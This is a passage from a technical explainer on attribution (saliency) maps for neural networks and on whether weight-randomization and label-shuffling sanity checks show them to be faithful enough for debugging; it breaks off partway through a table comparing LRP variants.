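# Can attribution explanations be trusted for debugging models? What sanity checks can and cannot show

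## What attribution maps are and what debugging needs from them

An attribution map is a list of scores, one for each feature of an input, meant to show how much that feature mattered to one output of a machine learning model. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. For an image, software usually draws the scores as a heat map, which researchers also call a saliency map. The models are mostly neural networks, which compute an output through many layers of simple arithmetic, using millions of numbers called weights that are adjusted during training. Nobody can tell from reading the weights why a model labelled one chest X-ray as pneumonia and not the next. An attribution map is meant to help by showing which pixels mattered most to each result.

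Engineers use attribution maps to debug models, which means finding out that a model is faulty and what the fault is. If the high scores on an X-ray fall on a hospital's tag in the corner and not on the lungs, something probably went wrong in training. That inference holds only if the scores match what the model responds to, and the procedure that computes them can also go wrong. Sanity checks are simple tests of that procedure. The best-known one is to replace the model's weights with random ones and see whether the map changes.

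Some models are small enough to check by eye. For f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 0x₂, the input (2, 5) gives an output of 6. Raising x₁ by one raises the output by 3, and changing x₂ has no effect. One good map is (3, 0), which gives the sensitivity of the output to each feature. Another is (6, 0), which gives each feature's contribution to the output. A procedure that copied the input would return (2, 5), assigning most of the credit to the feature that has no effect. It would also return the same map if the coefficient 3 became 300.

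### How the common methods compute their scores

Let f(x) stand for the score that a network computes for one class, say "dog", and xᵢ for feature i of the input. The plainest method is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly:

sᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, argued for using the gradient by analogy with linear models, whose weights show which features matter. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and that function's weights are the gradient. For colour photographs, they took the gradient's absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel.

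Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative jumps about between images that look identical to a person. Their method averages it over n copies of the input, each with random noise added:

sᵢ = (1/n) Σ ∂f(x + noise)/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input turns a sensitivity into a contribution:

sᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, this is exactly what each feature adds to the total. But Smilkov and colleagues point out that a feature whose value is zero always scores zero. If 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on the ball.

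Both the gradient and gradient times input fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x alone accounts for the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features (for photographs, often a black image). It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

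sᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Guided backpropagation changes the calculation of the gradient itself. A program finds a gradient by working backwards from the output and passing a signal R from each layer to the one below. At a ReLU unit with input z, the ordinary rule lets the signal through when z was positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, requires a positive signal as well:

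R′ = R if z > 0 and R > 0; otherwise R′ = 0

The resulting scores are no longer the derivative of f. They also cannot show that a feature counts against the class, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards too, but what it passes down is the output score. Each unit j divides its share Rⱼ among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

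Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

If a unit has a share of 6 and received 1 from one input and 2 from another, it sends 2 back to the first and 4 back to the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, lists several LRP rules. One adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, and another gives positive contributions extra weight. LRP overlaps with gradient methods. In a ReLU network without constant (bias) terms, the small-constant rule, applied at every layer, reduces to gradient times input.

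*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a method for convolutional networks, the standard design for images over many years. Such a network holds its intermediate results as grids A₁, A₂ and so on, each marking where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the grids of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

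map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ), with wₖ = the mean of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions

The map is coarse because these grids have far fewer cells than the image has pixels. A variant called Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

LIME and the general-purpose form of SHAP need no access to the inside of the network. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. With more than about 20 features, the exact average takes too much computation, so software estimates it from a sample.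 SHAP also needs a rule for what to put in place of features that have not yet been added.

For the linear model 3x₁ + 0x₂ at the input (2, 5), the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation all return (3, 0). Gradient times input and LRP return (6, 0), as do integrated gradients and SHAP with a baseline of zero. The methods within each group give different results only on networks whose attributions nobody can check by eye.

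### Faithful maps and plausible maps

An attribution map is faithful if its scores match what the model responds to, and plausible if it convinces the person looking at it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that researchers often confused the two, and they considered this dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

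People cannot tell by inspection whether a map is faithful, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users do better work with the maps does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the predictions that come with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

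A plausible attribution map can mislead someone who is debugging a model. If a classifier has learned to recognise cows by the grass under them, its map should show high scores on the grass, even though that looks strange. A method that always outlined the cow would look more plausible but would hide the fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it misleads. They want faithfulness judged by degree, according to whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task, model or kind of input. That seems the right standard for an engineer, who needs a map that is reliable about the fault being debugged.

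### Why there is usually no answer key

For most models, nobody has the correct attribution map, so the simplest check, comparing each map with the correct one, isn't possible. Part of the reason is that, as Wang and colleagues note, a map for an input with d features contains d unknown scores, while the model supplies only one output to determine them. Infinitely many maps are consistent with that output. Requiring the scores to add up to the output fixes their total but not how it is divided among the features.

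Even full knowledge of the model does not always determine a single correct attribution map. Sarpong and Commey take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives (½, ½) from a baseline of (0, 0), but (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0), since only x₂ has changed. Both maps are right, because they explain the change in output from different baselines.

It is also hard to tell a bad map from a bad model. If scores are scattered over an empty patch of sky, the method may be producing noise, or the network may really depend on those pixels. Smilkov and colleagues faced this doubt about speckled gradient maps. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no experimental test they could think of separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving method, or either of these from side effects of altering the input. They turned instead to axioms, properties that any acceptable method should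 have, such as giving a score of zero to a feature on which the function does not depend. Axioms rule out some methods, but a method may satisfy several of them and still be of little use for understanding a particular network.

Measuring how much of an attribution map's score falls inside a box that people have drawn around the animal shows how well the map agrees with the annotators. But a model may have good reason to use the surroundings too. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the leaf in a butterfly image also received high scores. Experimenters do know the correct attributions for toy formulas and, to some extent, for models in which they have deliberately planted a fault.

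### What debugging asks of a map

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model's weights, or the input at the time of use. They test four kinds of fault, two of which come from the training data, and the map has to show something different to reveal each kind.

| Kind of fault | Example | What a useful map would have to do |
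|---|---|---|
| Spurious signal in the training data | Every bird in the training set appears against blue sky, so the model learns to associate sky with "bird" | Put high scores on the sky |
| Wrong labels in the training data | Some photographs of dogs carry the label "bird" | Differ, for a mislabelled photograph, from the map it would have had with the right label |
| Damaged weights | An error in the code resets some layers to random starting values | Change when the weights change |
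| Inputs unlike the training data | A model meets a new kind of image, or images that a program has prepared differently | Look unlike the maps of ordinary inputs |

Attribution is best suited to finding spurious signals, because the signal is part of the input and can receive a score. The engineer still has to notice the high scores and recognise them as a fault, which is easier with a blue sky than with a faint texture. Attribution is much less suited to finding wrong labels, because the label is not a feature of the input and the map can show the error at most indirectly. For damaged weights and unfamiliar inputs, the engineer also needs maps from a healthy model or from ordinary inputs for comparison. A method could therefore work well for one kind of fault and be useless for another, so a claim that it "works for debugging" is of little use unless it specifies the fault.

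Before it can meet any of these demands, the map has to depend on the model. This condition is necessary, because a map can't be useful for debugging without it, but not sufficient, because meeting it doesn't guarantee that the map is useful. Similarly, a petrol car needs fuel to run, but it won't run on a full tank if the battery is flat.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, apply this reasoning to the weights. The weights hold what the model has learned, so a map that stays the same when they change cannot help debug the model. They found that some widely used methods have this defect. The gradient of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ does not, because it is (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights do. But a map that changes with the weights can still be wrong. A procedure that returned (w₂, w₁) would also change whenever the weights do, yet for 3x₁ + 0x₂ it would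 attribute the output to x₂, which has no effect on it.

Researchers mostly use one of two similarity measures to decide whether a map has changed. The structural similarity index (SSIM) moves a small window across two images and compares their brightness, contrast and pattern within it. It equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they share less structure. Spearman rank correlation ranks the features in each map by score and compares the two rankings, ignoring the size of the scores. It equals 1 when the rankings match, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

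SSIM therefore approximates how similar two maps look, and rank correlation approximates whether they pick out the same features. Rank correlation also depends on whether the researcher keeps the signs of the values. The maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) assign opposite effects to every feature, and their rank correlation is −1. If the researcher first takes absolute values, as in many heat maps, the two maps become identical and the correlation is 1. Adebayo and colleagues therefore computed rank correlation both with and without absolute values in their 2018 paper.

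## The randomization experiments of 2018

An edge detector marks the places in an image where the brightness changes sharply, without using a neural network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues ran one on photographs of a junco (a small songbird), corn and a wheaten terrier. Its output closely resembled the attribution maps that some popular methods produced for an image classifier, and a person who saw only the pictures could have mistaken the edges for an explanation. The team therefore wanted a test that did not depend on how convincing a map looked. They destroyed what the model had learned, computed the map again and measured how much it had changed.

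### The argument for rejecting a method

For every attribution method, some changes to the model or the data leave the map the same. Adebayo and colleagues call these the method's invariances, and many are harmless. For instance, the gradient of 3x₁ + b is 3 for any constant b. This doesn't matter to an engineer who wants to know how strongly the output depends on x₁. But an engineer who suspects that a bug has altered b cannot use the gradient to check, because the correct and faulty models have the same map.

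The general argument runs as follows. Write E(x, f) for the map that method E gives for input x and model f, and suppose that f is a healthy model, g is a faulty one, and

E(x, f) = E(x, g) for every input x

If models f and g produce the same maps, any rule for reading the maps gives the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them. Engineers therefore cannot use the method to tell f from g, even with practice in reading heat maps, although it may still be useful for something else.

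Adebayo and colleagues applied this argument to two changes: replacing the weights with random numbers, and training on shuffled labels. Both are much more drastic than a small fault in a real model. But a map that stayed the same for every random draw of the weights would not depend on the weights, so it could not reveal any fault in them, large or small.

The argument is conclusive only when the maps are identical. Real maps are similar to some degree, and the paper sets no similarity score below which a method passes. It judges methods by pictures and curves of similarity scores. Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as a first check for people who design attribution methods, and said they did not intend the tests as a verdict on existing methods.

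### Replacing the weights layer by layer

The largest experiment used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. Adebayo and colleagues treated the network as 17 blocks: the output layer, which produces the class scores; eleven compound blocks, each with filters of several sizes; and five plain convolutional layers nearest the input. Cascading randomization then went like this:

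1. Compute the map for a photograph with the learned weights in place.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and compute the map for the same photograph again.
3. Leave the output layer random, randomize the next block down as well, and compute the map again.
4. Carry on to the layer nearest the input, at which point nothing learned remains.
5. Compare each of the 17 new maps with the original.

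The random numbers came from a bell curve with its extremes cut off. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

The first replacement ruins the classifier because it turns each class score into a random mixture of the patterns that the lower layers detect. The score for "junco" no longer has anything to do with juncos, so a map faithful to that score should change immediately.

Because the cascade randomizes layers cumulatively, it cannot show how much a map depends on any single layer. The team also randomized one layer at a time, keeping the learned weights in all the others. The results agreed with those of the cascade.

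They repeated both versions on small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One design was convolutional, and the other was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit receives a signal from every unit in the layer below. On MNIST, the convolutional design classified 99.2% of the test images correctly and the perceptron 98.7%, so both had learned a lot that randomization could destroy.

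The team drew each map twice, once in absolute values and once with different colours for positive and negative scores. They computed rank correlation with and without the signs for all the networks. For the ImageNet photographs they added SSIM and a measure that compares the directions of edges in matching parts of two maps. They also compared the maps of 50 photographs with random noise, to see how each measure scores unrelated images. For the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on every measure.

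Adebayo and colleagues rescaled each map to run from −1 to 1 before comparing them, which removes differences in overall size. For example, the gradient maps of 3x₁ + 0x₂ and 300x₁ + 0x₂ are (3, 0) and (300, 0), and both become (1, 0). The measurements would therefore have missed a fault that multiplied the output by a hundred, even though such a fault changes the raw gradient. Adebayo and colleagues accept that rescaling hides some properties, such as that integrated gradients scores add up to a meaningful total, but they argue that this does not affect how people perceive the pictures.

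### How each method responded

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps both changed markedly as the weights became random, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods pass. The evidence for Grad-CAM is mixed, however, because its SSIM stayed high throughout, among the scores of the methods that failed. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often blank over much of the image, and SSIM rates two blank windows as alike.

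Guided backpropagation failed the weight randomization test, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, its product with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation ignores the weights of the higher layers. Randomizing the lower layers does distort its map, but even with every weight random, the map still looks very much like the input image. The published paper overstated the result, reporting no change in either method's map on any network, however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues corrected this in a note posted with their code, and they consider their overall findings unchanged.

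The correction matters for debugging because the strict argument for rejection depends on where the fault lies. If the fault is in the upper layers, the faulty model's map matches the healthy model's, and the argument holds. If the fault is lower down, the map changes, but someone who has never seen the undistorted picture of a bird is unlikely to notice that this one is somewhat distorted. Theoretical work from the same period had already suggested that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input whatever the weights are.

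The result for Guided Grad-CAM is harder to accept. The method multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, so when the Grad-CAM map changes, the product should change too, at least in which parts of the image are blank. A peer reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures in the submitted draft looked identical to those of guided backpropagation. In one of them, a corner stayed bright although Grad-CAM had assigned it zero. If the code left out the multiplication, the experiment tested guided backpropagation twice, which would leave the finding on Guided Grad-CAM unsupported without affecting the one on guided backpropagation.

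Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of the junco remained visible in their maps after the team had randomized successive blocks, and the rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and the measure of edge directions all reflected the resemblance. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On Inception v3, the signed curves for these two methods and the plain gradient overlapped. By the signed measure, then, integrated gradients responded to the random weights as much as the plain gradient, which passed the test.

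Adebayo and colleagues concluded only that a person looking at either method's maps could not tell apart two networks of the same design with very different weights. They did not class either method as a clear pass or a clear failure. How serious this is depends on how an engineer uses the map. An engineer who looks at a heat map of absolute values sees the bird with either network, but one who relies on the signs, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the class, would get a completely different answer from the random network. Later researchers disputed whether a fair test should drop the signs.

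### Why multiplying by the input preserves its outline

The outline survives because both methods multiply something by the input. A row of six pixels is enough to show the effect. The first three are black and the other three are bright, and u and v are two sets of random numbers that stand in for the gradients of two unrelated networks:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
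|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Gradient u | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gradient v | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| x times u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | −4.8 | 1.8 |
| x times v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.4 | −6.3 |

In absolute value, the scores in the two products have the ranks (2, 2, 2, 5, 6, 4) and (2, 2, 2, 5, 4, 6), where the three zeros share the average of the lowest three ranks. The rank correlation is about 0.74, but all of the apparent agreement comes from the black pixels, which score zero in both products. The two products rank the three bright pixels in opposite orders, and the absolute values of u and v have a correlation of about −0.43.

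With the signs kept, the ranks are (3, 3, 3, 6, 1, 5) and (3, 3, 3, 6, 5, 1), and the correlation drops to about −0.03. The zeros now fall between the negative and positive scores and no longer dominate the ranking.

The same thing happens, less strongly, in images without any black. If the random gradients uᵢ are negative as often as positive and have an average size of m, the score xᵢuᵢ averages zero, but its average size is m|xᵢ|. A map of the scores' absolute values is therefore a noisy copy of the image.

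Adebayo and colleagues multiplied each ImageNet photograph by two random vectors and compared the products using all their measures. The input dominated the product even when the random vectors changed drastically. They suggested that methods multiplying the gradient by the input might mostly return the input when the gradients look noisy, as they often do. Even in a map of a trained model, part of the crisp outline comes from the multiplication, and an engineer cannot tell which part.

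A reviewer of the draft by Adebayo and colleagues thought the real fault was that these methods treat the value zero as special. This makes some sense for MNIST, where zero means no pen stroke, but very little for photographs. On this view, an engineer should avoid these methods for photographs whatever the randomization tests show, and the surviving outline is a side effect. The two criticisms are compatible, and both are reasons not to draw conclusions from the shape of such a map.

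A linear model, f(x) = w · x, shows the difference between the methods most plainly. The gradient is w, so random weights produce a map of pure noise, which does not look like an explanation. Integrated gradients with random weights give a noisy version of the input. Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly give the integrated-gradients map as (x − x′) times w/2, where x′ is the baseline. The gradient equals w at every point of the path, so its average is w and the correct map is (x − x′) times w. For 3x₁ + 0x₂ at (2, 5) with a baseline of zero, the printed formula gives (3, 0), although the output has risen by 6. The error does not affect the experiments, since halving every score changes neither the ranking nor the rescaled picture.

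### Training on shuffled labels

Random weights are an artificial fault, because no engineer would choose to deploy an untrained network. The second test uses networks trained in the normal way, but on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that one picture of a 0 might be labeled 7 and the next labeled 3. They then trained networks of the same designs as before until the networks' outputs matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. The networks could only do this by memorizing the label of each picture, since there was no pattern to learn, and they did no better than guessing on new images.

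The team then computed maps of the same test images for the network trained on true labels and the one trained on shuffled labels. To justify this comparison, they argued that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations had never shown anything about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. The guided backpropagation map also changed this time, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, which looks like a sensible explanation for a network that recognises digits. The integrated gradients and gradient times input maps changed mainly in the signs of their scores. The shape of the input stayed clearly visible in both, especially on MNIST, where the backgrounds are black, and the team thought an analyst could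 mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

This test is weaker evidence than the one with random weights, because it is less clear what a faithful map should look like. To memorize that a particular 0 is labeled 7, a network still has to tell that 0 from all the others, using information in the pen strokes. A faithful map might therefore highlight the strokes for both networks. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues objected that the features that help to classify an image could also help to memorize it. The reviewer still expected to see some difference, and after reading the team's reply still wanted a thorough discussion of the point. A map that keeps highlighting the digit under shuffled labels may not be wrong, although one that stays exactly the same is suspect.

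### Edges from a network with one layer

Adebayo and colleagues returned to the edge detector to explain why some maps look the way they do. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that most resembled the detector's output, and they also responded least to randomization. The team then erased everything from a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. The new maps looked very similar to those of the full photograph, which suggests that the methods were mostly using the edges.

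To see where the edges come from, the team analysed the simplest convolutional network they could. It slides one 3 × 3 filter with weights w over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Call the unit at a given position active, with a = 1, if its filter result is zero or more, and inactive, with a = 0, if the result is negative. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is then

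∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l each running over −1, 0 and 1

In this formula, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active, not directly on the pixel's brightness. In a uniform patch of the image, the same units are active everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some units switch off and the gradient changes.

A single row of pixels shows this in numbers. Let the filter compute twice the pixel itself, plus its left neighbour, minus twice its right neighbour, and let the row continue unchanged beyond both ends:

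| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter result | 1 | 1 | 1 | −7 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the unit at position 4 is inactive, because it lies just before the jump in brightness. Where all the nearby units are active, a pixel adds 2 through its own unit, 1 through the unit to its right and −2 through the unit to its left, for a total of 1. Pixels 3, 4 and 5 each lose one of these contributions. The dark and bright stretches therefore look the same on the map, and only the edge stands out, even though the filter was never trained.

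But the gradient map in this example is also correct, because the output responds three times as strongly to pixel 5 as to pixel 7. A reviewer of the work by Adebayo and colleagues made the same point in general terms, noting that a network with one convolutional layer is more or less an edge detector with pooling added, so edges in its map may not be a failure of the method. Another reviewer doubted that edges must appear at all, which is reasonable, since a filter with only positive weights would keep every unit in the row active and give a flat map. Trained networks process edges as well, so a good map of a good classifier may be full of them. If a method's maps look like the output of an edge detector, that is a reason to test the method, but not enough to reject it. The evidence against guided backpropagation is that its maps change little when the weights change.

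### What a failed test rules out

Randomizing the weights leaves the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections, unchanged. The architecture alone can be informative. Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which networks that started from random weights and saw only a single image learned to remove noise from it or fill in its missing parts. A map that ignores the weights may still reflect properties of the architecture, and the team would allow its use for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. Debugging is rarely such a task, since a sound network and a faulty one can share the same architecture. If a method fails the test, the team also rule out using it to find unusual examples in the data or to explain what relationship between inputs and outputs a model has learned. They suggest treating such methods as image processing, like edge detection or noise removal, which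 can be useful without explaining any model.

Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes specially designed tasks on which the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass.

Researchers still use the cascade on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image classifier that uses a transformer in place of a convolutional network. Like the 2018 experiments, it measures the rank correlation of absolute values. It also measures Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves rather than their ranks. Similarity after randomization was low, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses. The test cannot support that conclusion, because a map that depends on the weights can still be wrong. A reviewer who recommended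 the work of Adebayo and colleagues in 2018 had already warned that the tests can identify bad explanations but cannot really identify good ones.

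## Proofs that some methods ignore the upper layers

In the 2018 experiments, randomizing the weights of the upper layers hardly changed guided backpropagation maps, but the experiments did not show why. The reason is the rules that such methods use to pass signals backward through the network. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that guided backpropagation partly rebuilds the input image. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that several other methods produce nearly the same map whichever class is being explained.

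### How guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

Nie and colleagues compared the gradient and guided backpropagation with an older method, DeconvNet. The three methods differ only in how they pass signals backward through ReLU units. Like guided backpropagation, DeconvNet discards negative signals, but it ignores whether the unit's input was positive.

Their main theorem is about a small network with random weights. The network slides N filters over the image, sets negative results to zero and combines the rest into class scores. Take one patch y of the image. Let wᵢ be filter i, and vᵢ the weight that connects its result at that patch to the score of the chosen class. The patch then adds this to the guided backpropagation map:

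Σᵢ ReLU(vᵢ) wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0

Suppose a patch has only two pixels, so we can draw it as an arrow on a clock face, pointing to 2 o'clock. Twelve filters point to the twelve hours. Only the filters less than a right angle from the patch respond positively, which are those at 12, 1, 2, 3 and 4 o'clock. They lie evenly on both sides of the patch, so their sum also points to 2 o'clock. The factors ReLU(vᵢ) stretch some arrows and delete others at random, but with many filters these effects average out. The sum is then a copy of the patch, and all the patches together make up the image.

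Choosing another class makes no difference, because its random weights vᵢ have the same average once the negative ones are set to zero. For weights from a bell curve with standard deviation c, that average is c/√(2π). The gradient keeps the negative vᵢ, so the arrows cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet discards the negative vᵢ but adds up all twelve arrows, which also cancel. If the network has max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window, DeconvNet rebuilds the image too, though never perfectly, because pooling mostly selects filters that responded to the patch.

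The proof assumes that the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, that there are many filters, and that all patches, treated as vectors, have the same length. The last assumption is never quite true of a photograph. Because the calculation divides each patch by its length, dim areas come out brighter relative to the rest of the image than they were.

The number of filters required is less of a problem. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiment, 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels produced a recognisable picture of a tabby cat, while a network of 4,096 hidden units, each connected to the whole image, produced only noise. Even with 70,000 such units and a smaller image, the picture was worse than with 64 local filters, so the effect depends on small filters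 as well as on the backward rule.

An approximate version of the argument also applies to deep random networks. It explains the 2018 finding that the map still resembled the photograph when no learned weights were left.

For trained networks, Nie and colleagues have an argument but no proof. Trained filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map and the outlines remain. To argue that the class still doesn't matter, they plotted the weights leading into two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Both plots were similar bell curves, and they inferred that any two units in that layer would send back nearly the same map. This inference is weak because a histogram shows how often each weight value occurs, but not which feature each weight belongs to.

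Their experiments are better evidence. They compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images, and the maps differed far less for guided backpropagation and DeconvNet than for the gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed. An engineer who used guided backpropagation to investigate that mistake would see a panda in the map both before and after the alteration.

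### Why positive rules lead to a single direction

Leon Sixt, whom Nie and colleagues thank for finding an error in their proof, went on to study a wider family of methods with two colleagues. Their theorem applies to a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ⁺ is zᵢⱼ if that is positive and 0 otherwise

This is the α1β0 rule, and two related methods, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop, use it too. For a given input, each backward step multiplies the scores by a matrix Z that has no negative entries. The whole map is

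map = Z₁Z₂ ⋯ Zₙv

where v marks the class to explain.

Suppose a network has two classes and two features, and every layer multiplies the scores by M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Dividing M by 3 would give the fractions that the rule uses, without changing any direction. The starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the two classes. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The last three columns of the table repeat the calculation with a matrix that has a negative entry, [[2, −1], [1, 2]].

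| Layers passed | M: class 1 | M: class 2 | M: cosine | Signed: class 1 | Signed: class 2 | Signed: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 0 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | 0 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 | (2, 11) | (−11, 2) | 0 |

Each multiplication by M triples what the two maps have in common and leaves the difference between them at (1, −1). After ten layers, the maps would be (29525, 29524) and (29524, 29525), which would look the same on a heat map.

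Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens much more generally. Multiplying by a non-negative matrix only blends the existing columns in positive amounts, so the new columns lie between the old ones, and the angle between the outermost two can only shrink. In the limit, the product has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector c. Such a matrix can be written cγᵀ, and

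(cγᵀ)v = (γᵀv)c

The class v now affects only the number in brackets. That number scales the map's values and may flip their sign, but it doesn't change their pattern. Software usually rescales maps before drawing them, which removes the difference in scale.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The second condition rules out matrices such as the identity, [[1, 0], [0, 1]], which is non-negative but doesn't mix the entries of a vector. Convolutional layers come closer to violating this condition than fully connected ones, because a small filter mixes only neighbouring positions and a 1 × 1 filter mixes no positions. Convolutional layers therefore converge more slowly across the image.

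A real network also has a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product all pointed in the same direction, up to rounding error.

Matrices with negative entries can avoid this, but not all do. The signed matrix in the table rotates every vector by the same angle and stretches it by the same factor, so it preserves the angles between vectors. But repeated multiplication by [[3, −1], [−1, 3]] pushes the vectors for the two classes towards opposite directions along one line, so their maps end up the same except for the sign.

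### Which methods converge

To measure convergence in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues kept the weights fixed and randomized the scores that start the backward pass. They replaced the scores at an upper layer with two random vectors in turn, passed each one back through the network, and computed the cosine similarity between the two results at each layer. A value near 1 on this measure, which they call cosine similarity convergence, means that the starting vector no longer affects the direction of the result. They used 200 images, with five random vectors for each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a deeper network in which some connections skip layers) and a six-layer network trained on small photographs.

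| Method | Treatment of the backward signal | Did it converge? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP α1β0, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop | Keeps positive contributions only | Yes | Theorem and measurement |
| LRP α2β1 and α5β4 | Gives positive contributions more weight than negative ones | Yes, but α5β4 less strongly on VGG-16 | Measurement |
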